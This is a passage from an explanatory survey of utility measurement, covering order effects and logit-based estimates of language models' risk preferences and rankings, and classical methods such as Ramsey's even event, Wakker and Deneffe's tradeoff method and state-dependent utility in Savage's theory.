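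In the example, a large enough difference in value overrides position, but the answers only place the point of indifference between $1,000 and $10,000. A model that mildly preferred the car to $3,000 would give the same answers if position affected its choices more than that preference did.

Order effects can also distort the sizes of the gaps without changing the ranking. Suppose choices follow a logistic curve, being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds, and one outcome is better than another by 1. The model picks the better outcome 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which gives a fitted gap of 0.2. If the true gap is 5, the average is 94 per cent and the fitted gap is 2.8. The fitted scale therefore makes the larger gap almost 14 times the smaller one, when the true ratio is 5.

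Averaging the log-odds instead of the frequencies removes this distortion. For the smaller gap, the log-odds are 4 in one order and -2 in the other, which average to 1. For the larger gap, they are 8 and 2, which average to 5. This correction needs accurate probabilities even for nearly certain choices, and ten answers per order cannot provide them. A researcher with access to a model's internal scores can calculate the probabilities exactly.

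### Reading utility from internal scores

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / (exp(u(1)/τ) + exp(u(2)/τ) + ...)

where u is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the output. With τ at 1, the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" equals the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B".

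Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this formula is a standard random utility model, with logits as the utilities. The logistic curve, which is an assumption about how human judges make mistakes, describes how a language model's software actually picks a token. Logits also distinguish a utility gap of 8 from one of 12 without thousands of repeated answers, even though the choices are nearly unanimous in both cases.

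We still have to assume that the logits are a positive affine transformation of a utility that stays the same from one question to the next, with a common unit. The formula guarantees only the shape of the noise.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They read the logits of seven open-weight models and estimated the probabilities for five proprietary models mainly from repeated answers. They asked for a single token, so the models could not reason before answering. For a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in per cent, they fitted the utility

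V = m - β(m² + s²)

This is the expected value of x - βx², where x is the return. A positive β means risk aversion, and when β is 0, only the expected return matters.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. An agent with a β of 7/919, or about 0.0076, is indifferent between a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 and another with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. A model at the low end of the range would take the riskier portfolio, and a model at the high end would take the safer one.

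Some of the variation between models depends on the wording of the question. Ministral 3 8B had the highest β, at 0.0114, but two other wordings each reduced it to 0.0043. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three wordings gave 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.0002. Gemma 4 31B varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050. The estimates for the open-weight models stayed positive under every wording, but for some of them, changing the wording altered β as much as changing the model did.

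The order of the models' preferences was more stable than their intensity. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects, and between 86 and 100 per cent of the triples that tested transitivity were consistent. To test intensity, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B (odds that change by a factor of about 15) to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B (a factor of about 1.2).

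These scores measure changes in logits, but one unit of V changes the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma and only 0.039 for Llama. If the average scores represent typical changes, the extra portfolio shifts the gap by roughly 2 units of V for Gemma and 4 for Llama. Llama's gaps are therefore less stable than Gemma's on the utility scale, even though they look far more stable in logits.

The results on position partly support Mazeika and colleagues' reply. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs in which the model chose the same position in both orders. This happened in none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14 per cent of those that required trading return against risk, and 42 per cent of those between portfolios with equal fitted utility. Position therefore matters most near indifference. But the choices that trade return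 against risk are the ones that determine β, so a researcher who ignores position would distort the most important part of the scale.

Buchanan and Foster also checked whether their method could recover a known scale. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility formula, with β at 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. On new portfolios, the method recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. It can therefore measure a scale of this form when a model has one. The training adjusted the logit gaps directly, so the check doesn't show that models have such a scale without this training.

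### One ranking or several

All these fits assume that a model has one scale and that noise explains its inconsistent answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models and four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

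The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. For example, if it picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. This condition follows from the general form P = F(u(x) - u(y)) for any increasing F, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The test therefore doesn't require a choice between logistic and normal noise.

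Violations were larger than sampling error could explain for nearly every combination of model and task. They remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so prompt and position effects cannot fully account for them. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

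Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise explains the inconsistencies, but this holds only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity with a single scale. For example, suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.8 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The agent picks A over B 92 per cent of the time but A over C only 69 per cent of the time, because C's utility varies so much. A cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single scale, because the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time in any Thurstonian model, so no set of means can produce a cycle.

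Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but over many answers the model picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. The estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 to about 5, depending on the language model and the task. If a language model has several rankings, a single fitted scale averages over them and may match none of them, as happens when a reward model pools judges who disagree.

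A model can need several rankings because its knowledge is unreliable, not because it has several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for the populations of cities, which are a matter of fact. Multiple rankings also don't explain every violation of strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 3 12B's choices violated it for jokes, populations and half-lives, although the model needed only one ranking in each task.

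### Reasoning models and money lotteries

Several of these inconsistencies come from models that answered without reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on the four axioms of expected utility, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, they often failed even basic requirements, so Tak and colleagues estimated utilities only for a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B.

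This model chose between a sure amount S and a probability p of winning a larger amount G. Its choices switched sharply at S = pG, the gamble's expected value. Choices this consistent contain almost no noise, so only the lotteries can show how much more the model values one outcome than another.

The fitted utility was almost proportional to money, and the model appeared to use the stated probabilities with little distortion. But lotteries with a single prize cannot establish both. Suppose an agent's utility is the square of the amount of money, and it also squares probabilities. A chance p of winning G is then worth p²G², which is also the utility of receiving pG for certain. This agent therefore switches between the lottery and the certain amount at the same point as an agent that squares neither. A lottery with two prizes could distinguish the two agents. An agent that maximizes expected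 money would value an even chance of $100 or $50 at $75. The agent that squares both would value it at about $66, if it applies the squared probability to the better prize and the remaining weight to the other.

Qwen3-4B was risk-neutral, whereas Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion, and reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before choosing a portfolio, all four remained risk-averse. Estimates of β fell for two and rose for the other two, including Qwen3 8B. The format of the question may matter more. A choice between $5 and a 10 per cent chance of $100 looks like an arithmetic problem, whereas a stated standard deviation draws attention to risk. If a model treats the question as arithmetic, its choices about money would satisfy the axioms but would reveal little about how it values outcomes without a price.

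The measured scale also changed with the emotional context. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble had a much higher expected value. Shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with fear had a smaller and more gradual effect. In both cases the fitted utility curve became flatter at high amounts. A scale measured with a neutral prompt may therefore fail to predict the same model's choices in another setting.

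The model also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds, although Tak and colleagues had matched the expected values. An observer who assumed a 50 per cent chance of winning both gambles would wrongly conclude that the model valued the same prize less when the odds were unknown.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a scale that predicts a model's stated preferences also predicts how hard the model works for an outcome. They studied seven models and fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting different political policies. On average, the fits predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

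The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the pair without seeing the promised outcomes.

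The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so any average advantage was small. Larger gaps in fitted utility did not reliably lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

The models could write better texts, and the judges could recognize them. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct instruction to make a strong effort, the resulting texts won 76.8 per cent of the time. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its texts won 61.2 per cent of the time. When the prompt promised to fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts written without any promise, so the stated consequences did affect what the models wrote.

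The accuracy of 94.4 per cent supports the fitted ranking but is weak evidence for the sizes of the gaps. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to zero when they asked about preferences, which makes a model give essentially the same answer each time. Each outcome in a pair could therefore win in both orders, in one or in neither, and it won in exactly one when position decided the answer. The sizes of the gaps depend heavily on these order effects and on inconsistencies between different pairs. Inaccurate gaps might explain why larger gaps did not lead to better writing, but they cannot explain the main result, because comparing the top third with the bottom third only requires a correct ranking.

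Even a perfect utility scale would not predict effort by itself. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the benefit of trying harder is

(increase in the chance of winning) × (utility of the outcome if it wins - utility of the outcome if it loses)

If the model believes that the competition is fictional, or that extra effort would not improve its chances, the first factor is close to zero and the outcome hardly matters. The experiment did not measure these beliefs, including the model's estimate of its own chance of success. The result is therefore compatible with either an accurate scale and a low probability that effort will help, or a scale that describes only how the model answers questions about preferences.

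Zhou and Ackerman favour the second explanation. They conclude that these preferences do not motivate models as desires motivate animals, and that a troubling preference in a forced-choice test is not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this for writing quality, but it did not include the most capable models available. It also doesn't cover cases where the model's output is itself a choice between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

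## The tradeoff method when probabilities are unknown

The standard gamble gives the wrong value when the agent acts on a different probability from the one the observer states, as with the coin that the agent wrongly thought was biased. Suppose an agent values C at 0, B at 0.8 and A at 1, and treats a stated 65 per cent chance as 80 per cent. It is then indifferent between B and a lottery with a stated 65 per cent chance of A and C otherwise, so the observer records 0.65 for B.

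An agent that believed the stated odds and valued B at 0.65 would give the same answer. The observer's figure also correctly predicts choices between B and other lotteries over A and C, as long as someone states the odds in the same way. But its predictions can be wrong when the odds come from elsewhere. If the agent has worked out for itself that an event has a 70 per cent chance, the observer will expect it to give up B for a gamble that gives A if the event happens and C otherwise, but the agent will keep B.

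The same problem affected Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee's 1951 study, the first attempt to measure utility from real bets. They let 14 people accept or refuse bets that would either lose 5 cents or win some larger amount, and assumed that people used the objective probabilities. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, object that the answers fit another assumption equally well. Suppose someone is indifferent between not betting and an even chance of winning 10 cents or losing 5. A gain of 10 cents may matter only as much to this person as a loss of 5, or every cent may matter equally and the person may act as if the chance of winning were one third.

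### Ramsey's even event

Ramsey solved this by using the agent's own choices to identify an event with a probability of one half. The agent must not care about the event in itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of the number of stars being even. The textbook calls an event N neutral if the agent is indifferent between having any reward with N and having the same reward without N.

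The observer then offers a choice between "A if N, C otherwise" and "C if N, A otherwise". An agent that considers N more likely than not will take the first gamble, and one that considers it less likely will take the second. If the agent is indifferent and its own probability of N is n, then

n × u(A) + (1 - n) × u(C) = n × u(C) + (1 - n) × u(A)

(2n - 1) × (u(A) - u(C)) = 0

Since A and C differ in utility, n must be one half. The observer has found an even chance without mentioning a probability.

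The observer can now halve utility intervals with gambles on N, as in the certainty-equivalent method with even-chance lotteries. An outcome that is as good as "A if N, C otherwise" has a utility of 0.5, and further gambles narrow down B's utility. The observer can also measure outcomes better than A. If the agent is indifferent between "C if N, D otherwise" and "the outcome with utility 0.5 if N, A otherwise", then u(D) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

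With the utilities in hand, the observer can measure the agent's probability for any other event. If a sure outcome is as good as a gamble on the event, then

probability = (u(sure outcome) - u(worse prize)) / (u(better prize) - u(worse prize))

The agent in the first example was indifferent between B and a lottery with a stated 65 per cent chance of A. The formula gives (0.8 - 0) / (1 - 0) = 0.8, which is the probability the agent actually acted on.

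Ramsey's method requires a neutral event that the agent considers as likely as not, and an outcome midway in value between any two others. Ramsey included these requirements among his axioms, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to meet them. Offering a gamble can also change what it is supposed to measure. Someone seriously offered peace in Syria if the number of stars is even would have to revise many beliefs, and their choice would reflect the revised beliefs.

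### Bets on nonsense syllables

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tried Ramsey's idea at Stanford in 1954 and reported the work in their book *Decision Making* (1957). They recruited 19 male students who had signed up for stapling work at a dollar an hour. Each received two dollars for a two-hour session and gambled with that money.

Finding an even event was difficult. Most people preferred one side of a coin, and most preferred either the odd or the even numbers on a die. The researchers therefore had dice made with a nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. This worked for all 19 students, who would bet on either syllable if it paid one cent more.

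The researchers gave a loss of 4 cents a utility of -1 and a gain of 6 cents a utility of 1. They then looked for a loss such that an even bet between it and the 6-cent gain was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. Its utility u satisfies u + 1 = -1 - 1, so u is -3. Next they looked for a gain such that an even bet between it and this new loss was as good as an even bet between winning 6 cents and losing 4. Its utility v satisfies v - 3 = 1 - 1, so v is 3. Two more steps gave a loss with a utility of -5 and a gain with a utility of 5.

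For one student, the loss at -3 was between 10 and 11 cents, the gain at 3 between 11 and 12, the loss at -5 between 15 and 18, and the gain at 5 between 14 and 18. If every cent had mattered equally, the four amounts would have been 14, 16, 24 and 26 cents.

Any answers to these questions would have produced a scale, so the researchers tested it with four more comparisons. In one, the student chose between a 50-50 bet that won x cents or lost 4 and a 50-50 bet that won either 11 or 6. According to his scale, he should prefer the first bet once x reaches 18. Someone who cared only about average winnings would prefer it only if x were more than 21. The student chose as his scale predicted.

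Fifteen of the 19 students passed all the checks, and 12 of these had utilities that were not proportional to money. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble at all, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Two problems weaken this result somewhat. The first question involves a sure loss, so a taste for gambling could distort the answer. Also, for about a third of the students, the researchers shifted the first value by a cent or so until the next check came out right, so that check was no longer an independent test for those students.

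The scales were fairly stable. Eight students repeated the experiment after a few days or weeks, two of them twice. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the new range for an amount overlapped with the old one, and in 23 the two were identical. Four of the six failures came from one student, who had some difficulty with the language.

Davidson and colleagues also used the scales to measure the probability that seven students assigned to one side of a four-sided die. They had told the students that the die was fair, which implies a 25 per cent chance. Five students gave consistent answers. The midpoints of their probability ranges averaged about 21 per cent, and four of the five ranges were entirely below 25 per cent. This suggests that people can act on the wrong probability even for a simple die, although the researchers included the test mainly to illustrate the method.

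### How the unknown probability cancels

The tradeoff method, which Wakker and Deneffe published in 1996, doesn't need an even event. The observer can use any event E that the agent considers possible, such as a candidate winning an election, without knowing how likely the agent thinks it is. The observer also picks two reference outcomes, r and a better one R, which the agent can receive if E does not happen. The agent compares two gambles:

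- X if E happens, r otherwise
- x if E happens, R otherwise

The observer keeps x, r and R fixed and adjusts X until the agent is indifferent. If p is the agent's own probability of E, then

p × u(X) + (1 - p) × u(r) = p × u(x) + (1 - p) × u(R)

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p × (u(X) - u(x)) = (1 - p) × (u(R) - u(r))

This equation alone says little, because p is unknown. The observer therefore asks a second question with the same event and the same reference outcomes, but with y in place of x, and adjusts Y until the agent is indifferent again:

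p × (u(Y) - u(y)) = (1 - p) × (u(R) - u(r))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal:

p × (u(X) - u(x)) = p × (u(Y) - u(y))

Dividing by p, which is above zero, leaves

u(X) - u(x) = u(Y) - u(y)

The difference between R and r serves as a fixed unit of unknown size. The agent says how much more it must get if E occurs, in order to make up for getting r instead of R if E does not occur. Two improvements that make up for the same loss must be equally large.

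To build a scale, the observer uses each answer as the starting point of the next question. Suppose that an agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount, and that its own probability of E is two thirds. The observer knows neither fact. The reference outcomes are $0 and $16, and the sequence starts at $100. The agent first has to name the X that makes "X if E, $0 otherwise" as good as "$100 if E, $16 otherwise". It names $144, because

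2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4

The observer then replaces $100 with $144, and the agent names $196. Two more questions give $256 and $324. The observer assigns the five amounts the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These values are correct because the square roots of the amounts are equally spaced, at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18.

An agent with the same utilities who gives E a probability of one half would name $196, $324, $484 and $676. These amounts rise faster because a prize on a less likely event has to be larger to make up for the same loss, but their square roots, 14, 18, 22 and 26, are also equally spaced. In both sequences, $196 is halfway in utility between $100 and $324, so the two agents have the same scale even though they disagree about the probability of E.

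The observer can place other outcomes on the scale by comparing them with the sequence. If the first agent likes a holiday more than $256 but less than $324, the holiday's value is between 0.75 and 1. Reference outcomes that are closer together give a finer scale.

Wakker and Deneffe point out that the event doesn't need a precise description. An observer could tell a patient that an operation will "probably" succeed. It doesn't matter what probability the patient associates with this word, as long as it stays the same in every question.

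### Distorted probabilities

The derivation also works for an agent that does not follow expected utility. Suppose the agent gives E a weight s and its opposite a weight t, where s and t are any positive numbers, even ones that don't add up to one. The two answers then give

s × (u(X) - u(x)) = t × (u(R) - u(r)) = s × (u(Y) - u(y))

and s cancels just as p did. The agent that treats "65 per cent" as 80 per cent therefore gives correct answers about utility, even if the observer uses a lottery with a stated chance of 65 per cent as the event.

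In some theories, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse prize. One example is the agent from an earlier section that squares its probability of winning the better of two prizes. This agent passes Ramsey's test for an even event because it gives the better prize a weight of 0.25 in both gambles, so swapping the prizes makes no difference. But that weight then distorts the rest of Ramsey's procedure.

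Suppose this agent also values money by its square root, and the observer uses the even event with the same reference outcomes of $0 and $16. Starting from $100, the agent names $484 and then $1,156. The square roots are 10, 22 and 34, so $484 is halfway between $100 and $1,156 in utility. If the observer used Ramsey's method instead, the agent would judge an even gamble between $100 and $1,156 to be as good as $256. The observer would record a utility of 0.5 for $256, although its utility is only a quarter of the way from that of $100 to that of $1,156.

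For such agents, the event must always bring the better prize or always bring the worse one, so that its weight stays the same across gambles. The observer can ensure this by choosing reference outcomes that are both below or both above the whole sequence. Cumulative prospect theory, a widely used account of how people choose under risk, also weights gains and losses differently, so under that theory the outcomes in the sequence must be all gains or all losses.

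### Measuring the value of years and money

Wakker and Deneffe tested the method in two experiments with hypothetical choices. In the first, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. With one disease, the operations gave the reference outcomes of 2 or 5 more years of life. With the other disease, one operation gave 6 years, and participants said how many years the other would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. Three more questions continued the sequence.

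Participants did not know the exact chance of having either disease. The researchers said that about 66 per cent of people with these symptoms had the less favourable disease, but that those people were usually older and the chance was probably lower for the participants. They deliberately made the task difficult to show that the method works without known probabilities, and expected most people to give better answers if they knew the odds.

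The same people then answered certainty-equivalent questions, all using 50-50 gambles. Twenty of them also answered probability-equivalent questions, in which the better outcome was the longest survival in their own sequence and the worse outcome was 6 years.

The researchers excluded 13 of the 54 participants. One could not answer, five gave answers that implied preferring a shorter life, and three left questions blank. For the other four, no lifespan was long enough to continue the sequence.

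In the second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The reference outcomes were 10,000 and 80,000 German marks or Dutch guilders, and the sequence started at 100,000. The analysis covered 36 participants, after excluding five whose answers implied that they preferred less money and one whose answers were incomplete.

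If people maximized expected utility, all three methods would agree. The certainty equivalents would match the outcomes from the tradeoff method, and the probability equivalents would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The average answers were:

| Utility by the tradeoff method | Years, tradeoff method | Years, certainty equivalent | Probability equivalent for years | Probability equivalent for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
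| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The sequence for years rose from 6 to an average of 31.5 in steps of 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years. The steps grew longer, so later years counted for somewhat less than earlier ones. The standard gamble made this effect look much stronger. The step from 6 to 11.3 years covers about a fifth of the range and a quarter of the utility by the tradeoff method, but more than half of the utility by the probability equivalents. Of the 20 people who gave probability equivalents for years, 14 gave higher values than expected utility predicts for all three outcomes, and the other 6 did so for one or two.

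The certainty equivalents were closer to the tradeoff results. For years the difference was statistically significant, but for money it was not.

Wakker and Deneffe offer two explanations. People may give too much weight to certainty, which would affect both standard-gamble methods because each compares a risk with a sure outcome. People asked to name a probability may also focus too much on the probabilities, which would make them still more cautious. A single distortion of the stated probabilities cannot explain all the results, because it would produce the same probability equivalents for years and money at the same utility, but at a utility of 0.25 the averages were 0.535 for years and 0.358 for money. Either the distortion depends on what is at stake, or the two groups differed.

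The experiments show that the methods disagree, but they cannot show that the tradeoff method is correct. The case for it rests on its derivation, which holds under more theories of choice than the standard gamble's does. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the gap, since everyone answered the tradeoff questions first and the probability-equivalent questions last. Sixteen of the 81 participants added the same amount at every step of the tradeoff sequence, which could mean that each year or each mark mattered equally to them, or that they were taking a shortcut. Certainty-equivalent questions allow a similar shortcut, and 20 participants answered them by calculating the average.

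### Costs and remaining assumptions

In the tradeoff method, people compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome, and Wakker and Deneffe found that participants had more trouble understanding the questions at first. The method also needs one more question than the standard gamble to find the same number of utilities, because it doesn't rely on a known probability.

Errors accumulate because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the error in the ninth value is about three times the error in the first. An observer can look for such errors by repeating part of the sequence with different reference outcomes or another event, because under expected utility, steps that are equal with one choice of reference outcomes and event must also be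 equal with any other.

Like the certainty-equivalent method, the tradeoff method needs finely graded outcomes, so it would not work for a choice between three jobs. The observer also can't decide in advance where a tradeoff sequence will end, which is why four participants ran out of years.

Davidson and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own method, which worked only if they could search for amounts with the right utilities. *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) describes a later experiment designed to measure the utility of outcomes other than money and to predict further choices from the results.

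The tradeoff method still makes one assumption about probability, that the agent gives E the same probability in every question. Suppose the agent with square-root utilities uses a probability of two thirds in the first question and one half in the second. It names $144 and then $256. The observer concludes that the utility of $144 is halfway between those of $100 and $256, but the three utilities are 10, 12 and 16, so it is only a third of the way up. The probability could change because the agent learns something between questions, or because the option it chooses affects whether E happens.

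### Learning from ordinary decisions

All these methods require an observer who can design the questions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study what an observer can learn by watching decisions that people make anyway. Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether to treat emergency patients for a heart attack. The doctor can make two mistakes, treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack or failing to treat one who is. The observer wants to know how bad the doctor considers each mistake.

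Only the relative cost of the mistakes matters, so Laidlaw and Russell set the cost of unnecessary treatment at c and the cost of a missed heart attack at 1 - c. If a patient has a probability q of having a heart attack, treatment has an expected cost of (1 - q) × c, and no treatment has an expected cost of q × (1 - c). Treatment is at least as good when

(1 - q) × c ≤ q × (1 - c)

which simplifies to q ≥ c. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 20 per cent therefore has a c of 0.2 and considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. This is the standard gamble again, with patients in place of lotteries. The observer finds the point of indifference by looking for the risk at which the doctor's decisions switch.

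If tests always revealed whether a patient was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat exactly the patients having one, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then estimate c reliably, however many decisions the observer saw.

When there is uncertainty, the number of decisions needed depends on how many patients have a risk close to the doctor's threshold. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 - δ, it is enough to observe

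ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the observer needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

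The doctor doesn't have to use all the available information. Suppose the doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and find the threshold from the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further condition on how the doctor's possible rules are related.

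However, Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the observer assign the same probability to a heart attack, given the information the doctor uses. If the doctor treats only patients whose risk he estimates at 80 per cent or more, but the true risk at that threshold is 65 per cent, the observer will record a c of 0.65 instead of 0.8. This also affects one of their proposed applications, checking whether a doctor applies the same c to patients with and without insurance. A doctor who considers the mistakes equally serious in both groups, but overestimates the risk in one, would appear to have two different values of c.

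The tradeoff method could separate the doctor's values from these beliefs, but it needs questions that change the outcomes while keeping the event the same. In the emergency room, the probability changes from patient to patient but the outcomes don't.

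## Rewards that vary with the state and odds that vary with the act

The tradeoff method cancels the agent's probability of an event without measuring it. An observer could instead try to measure that probability from the agent's bets and then use it in a standard gamble. Suppose the agent is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 with a stated 30 per cent chance. If the agent believes the stated chance, its own probability of rain seems to be 30 per cent. Ramsey, Savage and the statistician Bruno de Finetti all based theories of probability on such choices.

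The inference also assumes that $100 is worth as much to the agent in rain as in dry weather, and that the agent can't affect the weather. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, shows how both assumptions can fail. An archer at the Olympics is indifferent between betting $100 on winning, on losing and on heads in a coin toss, which suggests a 50 per cent probability of winning. With $100,000 at stake, the archer may no longer be indifferent. A bet on losing would give the archer a reason to miss the target, so the probability of winning would depend on the bet. Winning might also turn the archer from a sports teacher into a rich manufacturer of sports equipment, who would care less about another $100,000, so the utility of the money would depend on the state.

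### Savage's setting

Savage's 1954 theory derives probabilities and utilities together from choices between acts. A state describes how all the relevant uncertainties turn out, so exactly one state is true. An act, such as the gamble "A if it rains, C otherwise", assigns an outcome to every state. The agent ranks all conceivable acts without being given any probabilities.

If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, there are probabilities p(s) and a utility function u such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility:

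EU(f) = p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + ...

Here f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. According to the theorem's uniqueness clause, only one set of probabilities fits the agent's choices, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Three of the axioms matter for what follows:

- P2: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes does not change which act the agent prefers.
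- P3: if the agent prefers one prize to another, it also prefers to receive that prize in any event it considers possible, whatever it receives otherwise.
- P4: if the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, it would do so for any pair of better and worse prizes.

### Other probabilities that fit the same bets

The probabilities are unique only if each prize has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows what happens without this assumption. Let q be any other set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. Then

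p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x)

If one agent has probabilities p and utility u, and another has probabilities q and values prize x at (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x) in state s, then for any act the two agents calculate the same expected utility, so they make identical choices.

For example, suppose the observer concludes that the agent gives event E a probability of 1/2. The same choices fit an agent that gives E a probability of 1/3 and values every prize at 1.5u if E happens and 0.75u if it doesn't, since 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2.

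The difference matters to an observer who chooses on the agent's behalf and knows the odds better. Suppose the true probability of E is one third, and the observer can get the agent a prize with u = 3 if E happens or a prize with u = 2 if it doesn't. If utility is the same in both states, the first option is worth 1 and the second 1.33. If utility is multiplied by 1.5 when E happens and by 0.75 when it doesn't, the first is worth 1.5 and the second 1. Which option is better depends on these factors, which the observer can't learn from the agent's bets.

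Ramsey's even event has the same weakness. An agent that is indifferent to which of two prizes goes with N and which with not-N may give N a probability of one half, or it may give N a probability of one third and value prizes twice as much when N happens. Ramsey's requirement that N be neutral excludes the second possibility, but Baccelli objects in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that this assumes the problem is already solved. The observer could test the requirement directly only by letting the agent choose whether N is true, which a bet on N doesn't do.

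Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, show that it can be unclear which prizes have a constant value. In their example, the states are exchange rates between two currencies. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if E happens and $2 otherwise. The agent is indifferent between $1 if E happens and $1 if it doesn't, so an observer who pays in dollars concludes that E has a probability of one half. An observer who pays in euros finds that the agent is indifferent between €2 if E happens and €1 if it doesn't, and concludes that E has a probability of one third, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Each observer assumes that their own currency has the same value in both states, but this can't be true of both currencies because the exchange rate between them changes.

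Schervish and colleagues' remedy is a hypothetical lottery that determines the state as well as the prize. For example, the agent might imagine that a coin toss sets the exchange rate, and compare two lotteries. The first pays €2 if the euro is worth $1 and nothing if it is worth $2. The second pays nothing at the first rate and €1 at the second. Because the two rates are equally likely by stipulation, indifference between the lotteries shows that €2 at the first rate adds as much utility as €1 at the second. The observer can then correct the bets in euros and obtain a probability of one half. However, the agent must say what it would choose in a situation it will never face, and must set aside its own beliefs about the exchange rate.

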